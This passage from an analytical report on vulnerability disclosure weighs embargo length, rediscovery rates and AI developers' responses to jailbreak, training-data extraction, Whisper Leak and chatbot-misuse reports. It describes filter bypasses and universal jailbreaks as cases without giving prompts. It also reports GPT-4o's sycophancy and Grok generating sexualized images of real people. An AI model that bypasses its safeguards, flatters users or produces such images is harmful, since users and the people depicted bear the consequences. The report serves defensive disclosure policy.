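The deadline may also have little effect, and whoever set it may have chosen a length that vendors could already meet. Google (2015) described its 90-day deadline as "reasonably calibrated for the current state of the industry". With a deadline chosen this way, many fixes would arrive shortly before it even if vendors ignored it.

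The number of newly published software vulnerabilities rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, yet the median fix time barely changed. If fix times depended only on the amount of engineering work, they should have increased. This suggests that deadlines and release schedules matter more, but the evidence is weak because the extra flaws may have been in products from vendors with spare capacity, or vendors may have used AI to write patches faster.

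A better test would give the same vendors different deadlines for similar flaws, ideally at random. If patches arrived earlier under the shorter deadline and were just as good, vendors must have had time to spare under the longer one. Including a group of flaws with no deadline would show whether deadlines help at all. Existing studies of the best deadline length have to make assumptions about both questions.

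### Why some reports never get fixed

Median fix times leave out the many flaws that nobody fixes. Lbath and colleagues compared programs that deliver reports in different ways. They included OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, which are automated testing systems that predate the use of language models for this work, and Big Sleep, FuzzingBrain and XBOW, which are AI systems that find vulnerabilities. They also included Patch the Planet, which the security firm Trail of Bits runs.

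| How the report arrived | Program | Flaws reported | Share fixed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Through the owner's normal workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| As a selected report | Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| As a selected report | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| As a selected report | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| In bulk | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
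| In bulk | Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| In bulk | XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

The gap between Project Zero's 93% and the 5 to 26% for bulk reports is too large to ignore, but it does not measure the effect of a deadline, because the comparison doesn't separate programs that set deadlines from those that don't. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programs also differ in what they test, how many of their reports are valid, how severe the flaws are and how old the reports are. Some maintainers had less time to act because their reports were newer.

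The low shares show that private notice often fails to produce a fix, even when the finder is a well-known company. Maintainers have to check each report before they can repair anything, and many reports are wrong. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only about 5% of reports in 2025 described real vulnerabilities. A deadline can get one report handled sooner, but it doesn't give maintainers more time. Lbath and colleagues advise finders who use AI to send only reports they have confirmed, each with a proposed fix.

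### What carries over to hosted AI models

None of these studies covers hosted AI models. The incentive probably applies to AI companies too, since they also have customers to lose and would rather announce a fix than admit they have none. A company with no listed shares won't see the one-day fall in share price that Telang and Wattal measured, but bad publicity can still cost it business.

The software timetable applies much less well to AI models. Schoen looked at 75 bugs in the browsers Chrome and Firefox and in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari. On average, developers took about 9 days to produce a public patch and another 37 to release a version containing it. So about four-fifths of the wait for a release came after the patch existed, not counting the time users took to install it.

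A hosted model avoids most of that delay, though its developer still has to test the change. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 took a little over two weeks. If vendors do tend to use whatever time they get, giving a model developer 90 days for a repair like this could leave users exposed for weeks longer than necessary. If the fix requires retraining the model, though, a deadline may not make it much faster.

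Fixes by other companies may also put less pressure on AI developers than on software vendors. Attackers can study a software patch to find a flaw that other vendors' products share. When an AI developer adds a filter on its own servers, outsiders have no patch to study, so other developers with the same flaw may feel no extra urgency.

A faster fix may still be incomplete. Lbath and colleagues report that, in software, Li and Paxson found about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. The danger is greater with models, where outside finders often can't tell a partial fix from a full one. If the finder accepts any change as a fix, a deadline may mainly speed up partial fixes. It helps to state in the first report what the fix has to achieve, such as blocking new variations on the same jailbreak.

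A deadline also works only if the developer believes the finder will publish. Google Project Zero can threaten to publish at fairly low risk because it usually releases only one part of what an attacker needs, and turning that part into a working attack takes considerable skill. It publishes immediately when a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, and says this policy has improved how vendors assess its reports.

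The same policy would be reckless for a universal jailbreak, where the prompt may be the entire attack. The developer may guess that a responsible finder would never release the prompt, in which case the deadline creates little pressure to fix the flaw. The finder can restore some of that pressure by threatening only to announce, on a fixed date, that the flaw exists, when they reported it and how the developer responded. This threat is more believable because the finder could carry it out while keeping the method private.

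## Judging the danger of waiting

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. If an attacker finds it during the wait, secrecy mostly hides the danger from the people under attack. Before agreeing to wait, a finder therefore has to judge how likely attackers are to discover the flaw on their own, and how much more harm they would do if it were published.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions under which private notice works for software: attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it faster than others rediscover it, and turning the patch into an attack must take long enough for users to install the update. The first two conditions matter as much for models as for software, but the third hardly matters for a hosted model because users never have to update it.

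### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rediscovery happens when someone else independently finds the same flaw. The best-known low estimate comes from Ablon and Bogart's 2017 study for RAND, an American think tank. They used data from 2002 to 2016 on a private stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. CyberScoop reported that others had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile after a year and about 40% after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives the risk for the first 90 days as less than 1%. On these numbers, rediscovery during a typical embargo is very unlikely.

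*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found much higher rates. It examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, mainly in the browsers Chrome and Firefox and the phone system Android, and counted how often two different parties had reported the same one. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In one famous case, Heartbleed, a hole in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within a few days of each other.

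For anyone planning an embargo, the timing of these duplicates is more worrying than the totals. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Combined with the totals, this implies that someone else reported roughly 6% of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 13% of the Android ones within a month.

The two studies' rates differ partly because they looked at different flaws. People who stockpile vulnerabilities have reason to keep the ones they expect to last, while reports to vendors include many easier finds, in products that many researchers search in the hope of a reward. The rates also measure different things. RAND's 5.7% is the chance that someone else finds a secret flaw within a year, while the 12.7% is the share of reported flaws that were ever reported again. A second report is unlikely once a flaw has been fixed, so many of those flaws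 were open to rediscovery for much less than a year, and the real gap is probably wider than it looks.

Neither study quite measures the chance of an attack, which is what a finder wants to know. RAND could count a rediscovery only if it came to light, and Herr and colleagues could count only people who told the vendor, so both would miss an attacker who found a flaw and quietly used it. On the other hand, most of the second finders counted in *Taking Stock* were presumably honest. Herr and colleagues also had to lower their first figures for Chrome and Firefox after learning that some apparent duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. Lawfare calls RAND's data small and potentially idiosyncratic.

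Even the highest of these rates doesn't justify publishing an attack method immediately. Waiting one month on an Android flaw carried about a one-in-eight chance that another party would report it, while publishing the method is certain to give it to every attacker. The risk of rediscovery is a good reason to keep an embargo short, but it justifies ending one only when there are signs that attackers already know about the flaw.

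### What attackers do after publication

This argument assumes that attackers use what they read, and the evidence suggests they do. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, found that disclosing a vulnerability increased the frequency of attacks, which then declined over time. Publicity therefore attracts attackers even as it makes vendors act faster.

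Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute later studied 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that when someone released exploit code (a working attack) before there was a patch, attackers got an average head start of 47 days. Companies running the software also took longer to deal with the problem, even after the patch came out. So although early exploit code may push a vendor to write a patch, it didn't seem to get customers to install the patch sooner.

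One weakness of the study, which its researchers acknowledge, is that publishing exploit code may make attacks easier to detect rather than more common, because makers of antivirus software can use the code to recognize them. The study also can't show how often publication leads to an attack, because attackers had exploited every vulnerability in the sample. Most of the exploits were also rare, with only 6% found at more than 1% of organizations.

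For a hosted model, the head start ends when the developer changes the service. If someone had posted the Fable 5 bypass on the day it was found, and Anthropic had worked no faster, attackers would have had a little over two weeks instead of 47 days. But they could have used all that time, because a published jailbreak is ready to use.

### How AI-assisted bug finding strains embargoes

Both rediscovery estimates come from 2017, before language models could find serious vulnerabilities on their own. If two people give the same model the same code, they may well find the same bug. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

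Other maintainers are less sure. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, wrote on the oss-security mailing list of being "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could easily repeat a discovery made with a language model, and to stop handling such bugs under embargo. Another worry was that a maintainer who asks a chatbot to help fix a secret bug might expose it to other users, because companies that run AI services often train on their users' conversations.

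Greg Dahlman replied that the second worry mostly assumed the wrong timescale. Embargoes for bugs reported to these lists last at most 14 days, while training a new model takes far longer. On rediscovery, Dahlman wanted to know how the bug had been found. Attackers could easily repeat a search done with a small free model on a home computer, but not one on which Anthropic had spent tens of thousands of dollars. Dahlman also argued that dropping embargoes would not speed up fixes, because language models had made it much easier to report bugs than to repair them.

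The next day Stanley summed up the arguments. In favor of going public, the projects had so many reports to handle in private that embargoes were being broken by accident anyway. Some developers had come to rely on AI so much that they resisted working on secret bugs without it. And a much larger group of volunteers could help if reports were public from the start. These arguments had surprisingly little to do with rediscovery. One argument for keeping embargoes was that AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could find the same bug with the same model is like saying that anyone can find any bug with enough time and money. Stanley took the modest position that projects should use embargoes only when necessary and be careful with shared AI services during them.

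Expensive searches get cheaper over time. On security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download catch up with the best closed ones after about eight months. In one case, a downloadable model nearly matched a restricted model at building attacks on browsers four months after selected partners got access to the restricted one. Both delays are longer than the usual 90-day embargo, so a bug that only a restricted model can find today may well stay hidden until the embargo ends, but probably not for a year.

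### The PHP embargo

An embargo on two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites, failed publicly in October 2026. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found them in August through a program that gave open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI, the security company Wiz and another organization later verified them.

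Lbath and colleagues describe this as three parties reporting the same flaw within six weeks, which sounds like rapid rediscovery. Krazit's account sounds more like one discovery that others checked. In *PHP2Shell*, written for Wiz, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) say their team uncovered the vulnerabilities, but they also thank Calif and OpenAI for their work on discovery. It is unclear how many of the finds were independent, so the case is weak evidence about how often rediscovery happens.

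A recent PHP vulnerability is evidence that an old flaw can suddenly become dangerous. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of PHP maintainers had known of the bug two years earlier. Exploiting it took a long chain of steps, which Tzadik and colleagues judged to be at the limit of what human researchers could manage. With the latest AI models, they built working attacks on several kinds of website in hours. Someone who stays silent because a flaw looks too hard to exploit may be proved wrong when the next model is released.

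Amazon, which runs decoy machines to attract attacks, recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the patch came out, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws, or whether the early attempts would have worked on a real website. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the details then leaked one day before the patch's planned release.

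The first attacker may have found the flaws independently or heard about them from someone who already knew. Many people did know, as Tzadik and colleagues thank nine companies by name, and "many others", for helping to prepare defenses. A leak and a rediscovery can look the same from outside, but the difference matters little to the decision about waiting, because attackers have the flaws either way.

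There were still far more attempts after publication than before it. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, then tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and more than a million by late that night. Some of these were probably only scans, and a day later nobody had tied any to a confirmed break-in. By October 28, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) was reporting 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government.

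The failure of this embargo doesn't mean that Calif should have published in August. That would probably have brought the same rush of attacks two months earlier, with no patch to install. Landolt and colleagues describe an economic model by Canann in which disclosure helps only if flaws are so easy to find that attackers will strike anyway, and if enough users still install the patch. Landolt and colleagues expect AI to make flaws that easy to find, but they assume this in their own model and did not measure it. Even if they are right, users still need a patch or some other way to protect themselves.

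### Whether attacks are coming sooner

Lbath and colleagues found no sign that attacks are arriving sooner after a flaw becomes public, which is evidence against AI helping attackers as much as the PHP case suggests. They used the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and looked at those listed within 90 days of their entry in the public catalog. The median time from entry to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Working exploit code didn't appear any sooner either, with a median delay of 5 days in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

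Lbath and colleagues offer two readings and say they can't tell from the data which is right. Defenders may have kept up even as findings became more numerous and more severe. Or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways that the records miss. AI can certainly do more than attackers have visibly done with it, because in demonstrations models have turned public patches into browser attacks within hours.

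Figures from the security company Mandiant, which Lbath and colleagues also cite, look much more alarming, but most of the change they show happened before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software. In 2018 and 2019, the first known attack came an average of 63 days after a patch. By 2023 the average was down to 5 days, and the estimate for 2025 is minus 7, which means that, on average, the first known attack came a week before the patch.

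Each year, CISA listed between 24% and 30% of these vulnerabilities as exploited on or before the day they entered the public catalog. This steady share may be the more relevant number for a finder, because in those cases attackers probably knew of the flaw while it was still secret or had only just become public. Attackers therefore often have advance knowledge of the flaws they care about most, and they already did in 2022. The figure leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have attacked, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of embargoes fail. The data stop with vulnerabilities published in mid-July 2026, so they can't reflect whatever changed in the autumn.

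### What is known about jailbreaks

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often two people independently find the same jailbreak. The rates for software vulnerabilities are a poor substitute, and it isn't obvious whether they are too high or too low for jailbreaks.

It is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. Two reports of a software bug usually point to the same faulty code, but a jailbreak is a piece of text that people can reword endlessly. Peng and colleagues used a language model to do the rewording in bulk. Rediscovery would therefore look very rare if we counted exact wordings and common if we counted strategies. Counting strategies is better for deciding on an embargo, because an attacker needs only one wording that works.

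Jailbreaks may be rediscovered more often than software bugs because so many people look for them at once, and a beginner needs only a chat window. Someone testing a competitor's product may also find the same method, and the first developer would never hear about it. But universal jailbreaks, the most serious kind, have become harder to find, according to the UK AI Security Institute. If a method took experts weeks to develop, someone else is less likely to find it in the same month.

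Keeping a jailbreak secret won't necessarily stop skilled and patient attackers, who may not need to rediscover it if they have another. Secrecy does more to stop people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could use a jailbreak but not invent one. These people presumably far outnumber the skilled attackers, so posting a weapons jailbreak would be unsafe even if the rediscovery rate were fairly high.

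Developers of hosted models could provide much of the evidence needed to judge the danger of waiting. Attempts to jailbreak such a model pass through the developer's servers, so a developer that keeps records can search them for earlier uses of a reported method. Software vendors, by contrast, can seldom see attacks on their customers' machines. Developers could also publish the share of jailbreak reports that duplicate earlier ones, the measure Herr and colleagues used for software. Neither approach works well for models people download and run themselves.

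A finder can ask the developer whether anyone used the method before the report. If someone did, the developer should block it immediately, and the case for a long embargo is much weaker. The finder still has no reason to publish the prompt. If the developer won't say, Dahlman's test is probably the best guide. Others probably already have a jailbreak that took one afternoon and a free account to find, but they may not have one that took a specialist team several weeks.

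Rediscovery matters much less for behavioral flaws, which do harm whether or not an attacker learns of them. The danger of waiting to disclose such a flaw depends on how many people use the model and how often the flaw harms them. If a model has ten million users a day and its flaw seriously harms one in a million of them, that is ten people a day, or 900 over a 90-day embargo. A warning wouldn't have helped all 900, but the embargo only hurt those it would have helped, unless it also brought the fix sooner.

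## Judging how AI developers respond to private reports and to public exposure

An embargo helps only if the developer uses the time to make a fix. In software, publication seems to make vendors patch faster, but nobody has repeated those studies for AI models, and AI developers don't publish the records such a study would need. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that policymakers and the public can't see how quickly developers deal with jailbreaks. The evidence is therefore limited to a few cases in which a finder, a developer or a regulator has given dates.

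### Seven cases with dates

In the table, "developer knew" gives the latest date by which the company must have known of the flaw. A partial fix leaves the flaw's cause in place.

| Flaw and how it came out | Found | Developer knew | Public knew | First change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reveals training data (private report) | July 11–31, 2023 | August 30, 2023 | November 28, 2023 | Probably by November 28, 2023 | Partial fix |
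| A variant of the same flaw (private report) | By January 8, 2024 | January 24, 2024 | March 19, 2024 | By January 29, 2024 | Partial fix |
| Whisper Leak, a privacy flaw in many chatbots (private report) | By June 2025 | June 2025 | November 7, 2025 | August 2025 (OpenAI, xAI), September (Mistral), October (Microsoft) | Partial fixes; other companies declined or never answered |
| Universal jailbreak of an xAI model (private report) | By October 2025 | October 2025 | August 3, 2026 | None known | No known fix |
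| Defect in ChatGPT's web crawler (private report, then publication) | Early January 2025 | By January 10, 2025 | Mid-January 2025 | By January 21, 2025 | Reported fix |
| Flattery in GPT-4o (public from the start) | Late April 2025 | April 27, 2025 | Late April 2025 | April 27, 2025 | Partial fix, then a rollback by April 29 |
| Grok's sexualized images of real people (public from the start) | First cases in May 2025 | January 5, 2026 | Widely by early January 2026 | January 9, 2026 | Partial fix |

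Response times alone are weak evidence that publicity works faster than private reporting, because the cases differ in many other ways. In the public cases, OpenAI changed GPT-4o within days, and X changed Grok within about two weeks of the worst abuse. Some companies took months to act on private reports, and others never did. Comparing these responses requires the details of each case.

### What private reports achieved

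*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) recounts how a member of the research team, while working on something else, noticed on July 11 that ChatGPT behaved strangely when given an odd kind of prompt. Nearly three weeks later, the team realized that the model was reciting text from its training data. Some of this text contained real contact details. The team sent OpenAI a draft of its paper on August 30 and published 90 days later.

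It isn't clear when OpenAI first acted. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), an account by two security engineers at Dropbox, gives two times for OpenAI's first block: after publication in one passage, and by the time of publication in another. The second is more likely, because 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* describes a failed attempt to reproduce the attack and reports the researchers' statement that OpenAI had patched it. Private notice therefore probably led to a change within the 90 days, but nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly when it was made.

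In Nasr and colleagues' terms, the change patched one exploit but did not fix the vulnerability, which was that ChatGPT had memorized a good deal of its training data. Another kind of prompt might still extract that text.

In early January 2024, Dropbox engineers got around the filter with a variation on the original prompt and extracted training data from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told OpenAI on January 24, and OpenAI asked for 90 days to confirm and address the problem. By January 29, two of the engineers, Breitenbach and Wood, found that a wider filter was blocking their prompts. OpenAI let them publish on March 19, 55 days after the report.

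OpenAI's five-day response was the fastest to any of the private reports, and it is a good reason not to assume that developers need as much time as they ask for. However, OpenAI only had to extend a filter it had already built. This fix was partial too, because it left the memorized text in the model.

In the first case, the filter didn't reach every user. In *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter for The Decoder found that the attack still worked on a copy of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A change to a hosted model reaches every user at once only if they all use the same host. When other companies also run the model, the finder has to check each company's version before treating the flaw as fixed.

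The flaw described in *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) is the best test of private reporting because it affected many companies, which heard about it in the same month. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. The paper showed that someone watching a user's encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider or a government, could often tell from the size and timing of these pieces whether the conversation was about a chosen topic, even without being able to read the words.

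The researchers, who both worked at Microsoft, began notifying companies in June 2025. They give dates only by month, so the response times are ranges. OpenAI and xAI took between 32 and 91 days, Mistral between 63 and 121, and Microsoft between 93 and 152. Other companies declined to make changes, and several never answered despite repeated messages.

The share of companies that acted is unclear. McDonald and Bar Or write that they notified 28 providers, but they tested 28 models from only 11 hosts, so they may have confused models with companies. The four companies that acted would be one in seven if there were 28, but more than a third if there were 11. Either way, most companies with the flaw had made no reported change when the researchers published in November.

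Microsoft was the slowest of the four, even though its own staff had found the flaw. It rated the severity as moderate, and by August it could have copied OpenAI's remedy, as it later did. A good relationship between finder and developer evidently doesn't guarantee a quick change, because the developer also has to think the flaw is urgent.

The remedy OpenAI and Microsoft chose was random padding, which adds meaningless text of varying length to each piece of an answer. McDonald and Bar Or measured its effect on GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, running on Microsoft's servers. They scored the attack on how well it caught conversations on the target topic without raising false alarms. A perfect attack would score 100%, and guessing about 50%. Padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%.

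Near the top of this scale, even an improvement that small can matter a lot to an eavesdropper. The researchers estimated how the attack would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For every model that scored above 97%, it could pick out a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. For a model that scored 93.4%, it could pick out only a twentieth. If the eavesdropper tried to catch a tenth, about 98% of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. These estimates extrapolate from limited data, but they explain how the researchers could call padding a partial mitigation and still judge that it probably removed the practical risk from current techniques.

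Without padding, the same Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% at first and 97.5% when the researchers collected new data for the padding test. Their padding comparison is fair because they gathered padded and unpadded traffic in parallel. But the score can shift by several points for reasons unrelated to a repair, and someone who tested the service once before a change and once after it could easily mistake such a shift for a fix.

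Microsoft announced in *Whisper Leak* (2025) that it had verified that the attack on Azure is no longer a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or are more cautious, warning that better techniques could change this. Both assessments of Microsoft's repair come from people at Microsoft.

The five-month embargo also left users without advice they could have acted on. Microsoft advises worried users to keep sensitive topics off untrusted networks, to use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides traffic from local observers, or to choose a provider that has added protection. A dissident could have followed most of this advice in June. But an early warning would also have told governments about the method before any company had a defense against it, so waiting until August seems easy to justify. By October, the delay was mainly helping companies that were slow or unwilling to act, while users of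 the unprotected services still had no warning.

xAI had sent only an automated reply to the fourth private report, Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak, when the story became public ten months later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave withheld the method and do not mention a fix. xAI may have blocked the jailbreak without telling anyone, or a newer model may have resisted it, but a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether either happened or xAI simply ignored the report.

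Yet xAI had dealt with Whisper Leak within about three months that same summer. One difference is that Microsoft's security response center, which handles vulnerability reports, helped notify the companies about Whisper Leak, whereas Barton-Cooper wrote alone to a general safety address. Another is that Whisper Leak looks like an ordinary privacy flaw, which a security team knows how to handle, whereas Barton-Cooper reported a problem with a model's behavior, which xAI's bounty program excludes.

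Developers have responded the same way to other jailbreak reports. In *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, Landymore reports that Michael Fire and Lior Rokach of Ben-Gurion University warned the developers of leading models about a universal jailbreak. Some developers didn't reply, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programs.

A developer's response to a private report may depend heavily on whether it considers the flaw a security matter. OpenAI confirmed Dropbox's findings as vulnerabilities and acted within a week. The jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper, Fire and Rokach reported were arguably more dangerous, but no team seems to have taken responsibility for them. Before agreeing to delay publication, a researcher can check whether the developer's published policy covers that kind of flaw. If it doesn't, the developer probably won't respond,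 and the researcher should plan for that from the start.

### What public exposure achieved

In January 2025, someone found that outsiders could use the program that fetches web pages for ChatGPT to attack other people's websites. The defect was in ordinary software around ChatGPT, not in the model's behavior. The finder tried to report it privately first and published it soon afterward. According to the finder's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, repeated attempts to reach OpenAI and Microsoft brought no reaction. BeyondMachines' *Flaw in ChatGPT API enables reflective DDoS attacks* (2025) lists the channels tried, including OpenAI's bounty platform, security team and support desk. Neither company had given a meaningful response by January 10. By January 21, after the defect had become public, a commenter in an online discussion said that the attack no longer worked.

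This pattern is consistent with publicity getting results, but the finder discovered the defect only in early January, so the developers had little time to respond in private. OpenAI took up to five days to block Dropbox's prompts and at least a month to act on Whisper Leak. It may already have been working on the crawler and might have finished at the same time without the publicity. Neither company acknowledged the defect publicly, so the only evidence for the date of the patch is one comment.

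GPT-4o's flattery became public almost as soon as OpenAI began releasing the update that caused it. OpenAI made its first change three days after the release began and completed the rollback about two days later. VentureBeat reported that the critics included former executives and AI experts as well as ordinary users, and so much criticism probably sped up the response.

OpenAI had also been warned privately before the launch, when some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead, and later called this the wrong decision. It had given a vague private concern less weight than favorable test results, but it couldn't overlook the flood of complaints after release. This doesn't prove that a private report from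 outside would have failed too, because someone who had measured how often the model flattered people would have given OpenAI the numbers that its testers lacked.

The rollback fixed the sudden change by removing what the update had added, but it didn't eliminate the underlying tendency toward sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. In its first statement, the company said the rollback was complete and promised changes to its core training techniques, but gave no date for them.

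Grok's case was uglier and took longer. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter a photograph of a real person and it would post the result publicly. Cases of Grok undressing women in photographs surfaced in May 2025, but the practice spread widely in late December. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1 and found that more than half contained people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom appeared to be women.

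Many news organizations reported that Grok had produced millions of sexualized images of identifiable people, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On January 9, X limited Grok's image replies on the network to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could abuse the tool there but did not make the tool any safer. By January 15, X had announced measures to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

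The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that those measures covered Grok's public replies but not the separate Grok assistant on X. Reports also suggested that on the morning of January 15 people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear.

Five months later, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI had agreed to only some of the commissioner's recommendations. At a press conference, the commissioner said the company's changes did not go far enough, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

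X made a first change quickly once the scandal broke, but public pressure seems to have done much less to make that change thorough. This was so even though the story was on front pages around the world, the victims included children, and the developer could change the product centrally. A finder who hopes to force a complete fix by publishing should therefore expect to keep testing after the headlines stop.

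### Whether publicity made the difference

Both of the cases that were public from the start became well known because they caused an outcry, and an outcry also makes a company hurry. Comparisons like this one usually leave out flaws that someone posted but almost nobody noticed. We would have to count those flaws too to learn the average effect of publication.

Some examples suggest that publication often achieves little. Fire and Rokach found that a jailbreak technique discovered more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading models. Landymore writes that the industry has long known about the threat, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the lack of a fix. In the summer of 2023, Dropbox published a description of prompts that exploited a weakness to make ChatGPT ignore its instructions. It later concluded that the training data flaw seemed similar. Breitenbach and Wood observed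 no block on such prompts until around the time the training data paper appeared that November.

A forerunner of Whisper Leak may be the most instructive case. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues showed that the sizes of the pieces in a chatbot's answer could reveal much of what the answer said. Cloudflare, which runs AI models, added random padding to its services that March. OpenAI and Microsoft added similar padding in the second half of 2025, which McDonald and Bar Or attribute to their report. Companies can therefore leave a remedy unused for more than a year after it becomes public, then adopt it when someone contacts them with evidence about their own product. This case is only suggestive, because OpenAI and Microsoft may have taken other precautions in between, and the newer attack may have worried them more.

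Private reports also have a selection problem, but its direction is harder to determine. Researchers who get a good result often mention it in a paper, while those who get no reply may write an angry article or just give up. Many successful repairs may also never become public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of Anthropic's bounty program, which forbid participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. If developers fix most of the flaws reported through such programs, the public cases make private reporting look worse than it is. Developers could correct this impression by publishing their repair figures.

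In Grok's case, the effect of publicity is hard to separate from that of government pressure. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting users. X restricted Grok's image replies on the day of the deadline. On January 12, Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and X announced broader measures within three days. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok in the meantime. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the investigation in mid-October.

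Whether this spoils the comparison depends on what the finder wants to predict. Regulators acted because of the press reports, so their pressure was partly an effect of publicity. A finder deciding whether to publish cares about all the consequences, including a regulator's letter, but can't assume that any regulator will take up a flaw that is less shocking or breaks no law. The Grok case is useful for predicting what happens when publicity brings in several governments at once, but of little use for predicting the effect of a blog post alone. Officials can also create urgency without a public campaign by the finder, as they did when US export controls preceded Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5.

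The repairs also differed in difficulty. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because the flattery had come with one recent update. A rollback could not have fixed ChatGPT's memorization of training data, since every model the researchers had studied memorized at least some. To fix Whisper Leak, companies had to change the format in which they sent answers. The difference between the three-day response to flattery and a two-month response to Whisper Leak mostly reflects the engineering each repair required.

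It is fairer to compare similar repairs by the same company. OpenAI first responded to the flattery by rewriting the system prompt, three days after the release began. It responded to Dropbox's private report by widening a filter, within five days. Both were small changes that didn't fix the underlying cause. Publicity made very little difference in this comparison, though two cases can't support a general rule. They show that OpenAI could act quickly without a public outcry when a credible report described a flaw that was easy to block.

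Response times also depend on the starting date. The response to a private report is timed from when the developer receives it, but the response to a public case is naturally timed from when the problem becomes impossible to ignore, which can be long after the company could first have known about it. OpenAI's response to GPT-4o looks less quick if timed from the testers' doubts before launch. X's first restriction on Grok came about eight months after the first reported cases, a longer delay than for any of the changes that followed a private report.

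The dates don't show that AI developers respond faster to public exposure than to private notice. Companies acted on private reports of leaks that their security teams recognized, sometimes within days, but they tended to answer jailbreak reports with an automated message or a note that the problem was out of scope. They made quick first changes after intense publicity, but did much less when few people paid attention.

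These cases give no reason to think that developers fix behavioral flaws sooner when notified privately, which weakens one argument for waiting to publish them.

### What a fair test would need

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third-party clearinghouse to collect jailbreak reports and publish how many there are, how severe they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. That would be a big improvement on the present silence, provided the averages included reports that developers rejected or never fixed.

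A useful record would include every report, with the dates when it arrived, when a person first replied, when the developer made its first change, and when someone outside the company tested that change on new examples. It would also need the dates when the public learned of the flaw, if it did, and when any regulator or government stepped in. To compare similar cases, researchers would have to know how severe each flaw was and whether the developer used a rollback, a filter or new training. They could then apply the hazard model that Arora and colleagues used for software.

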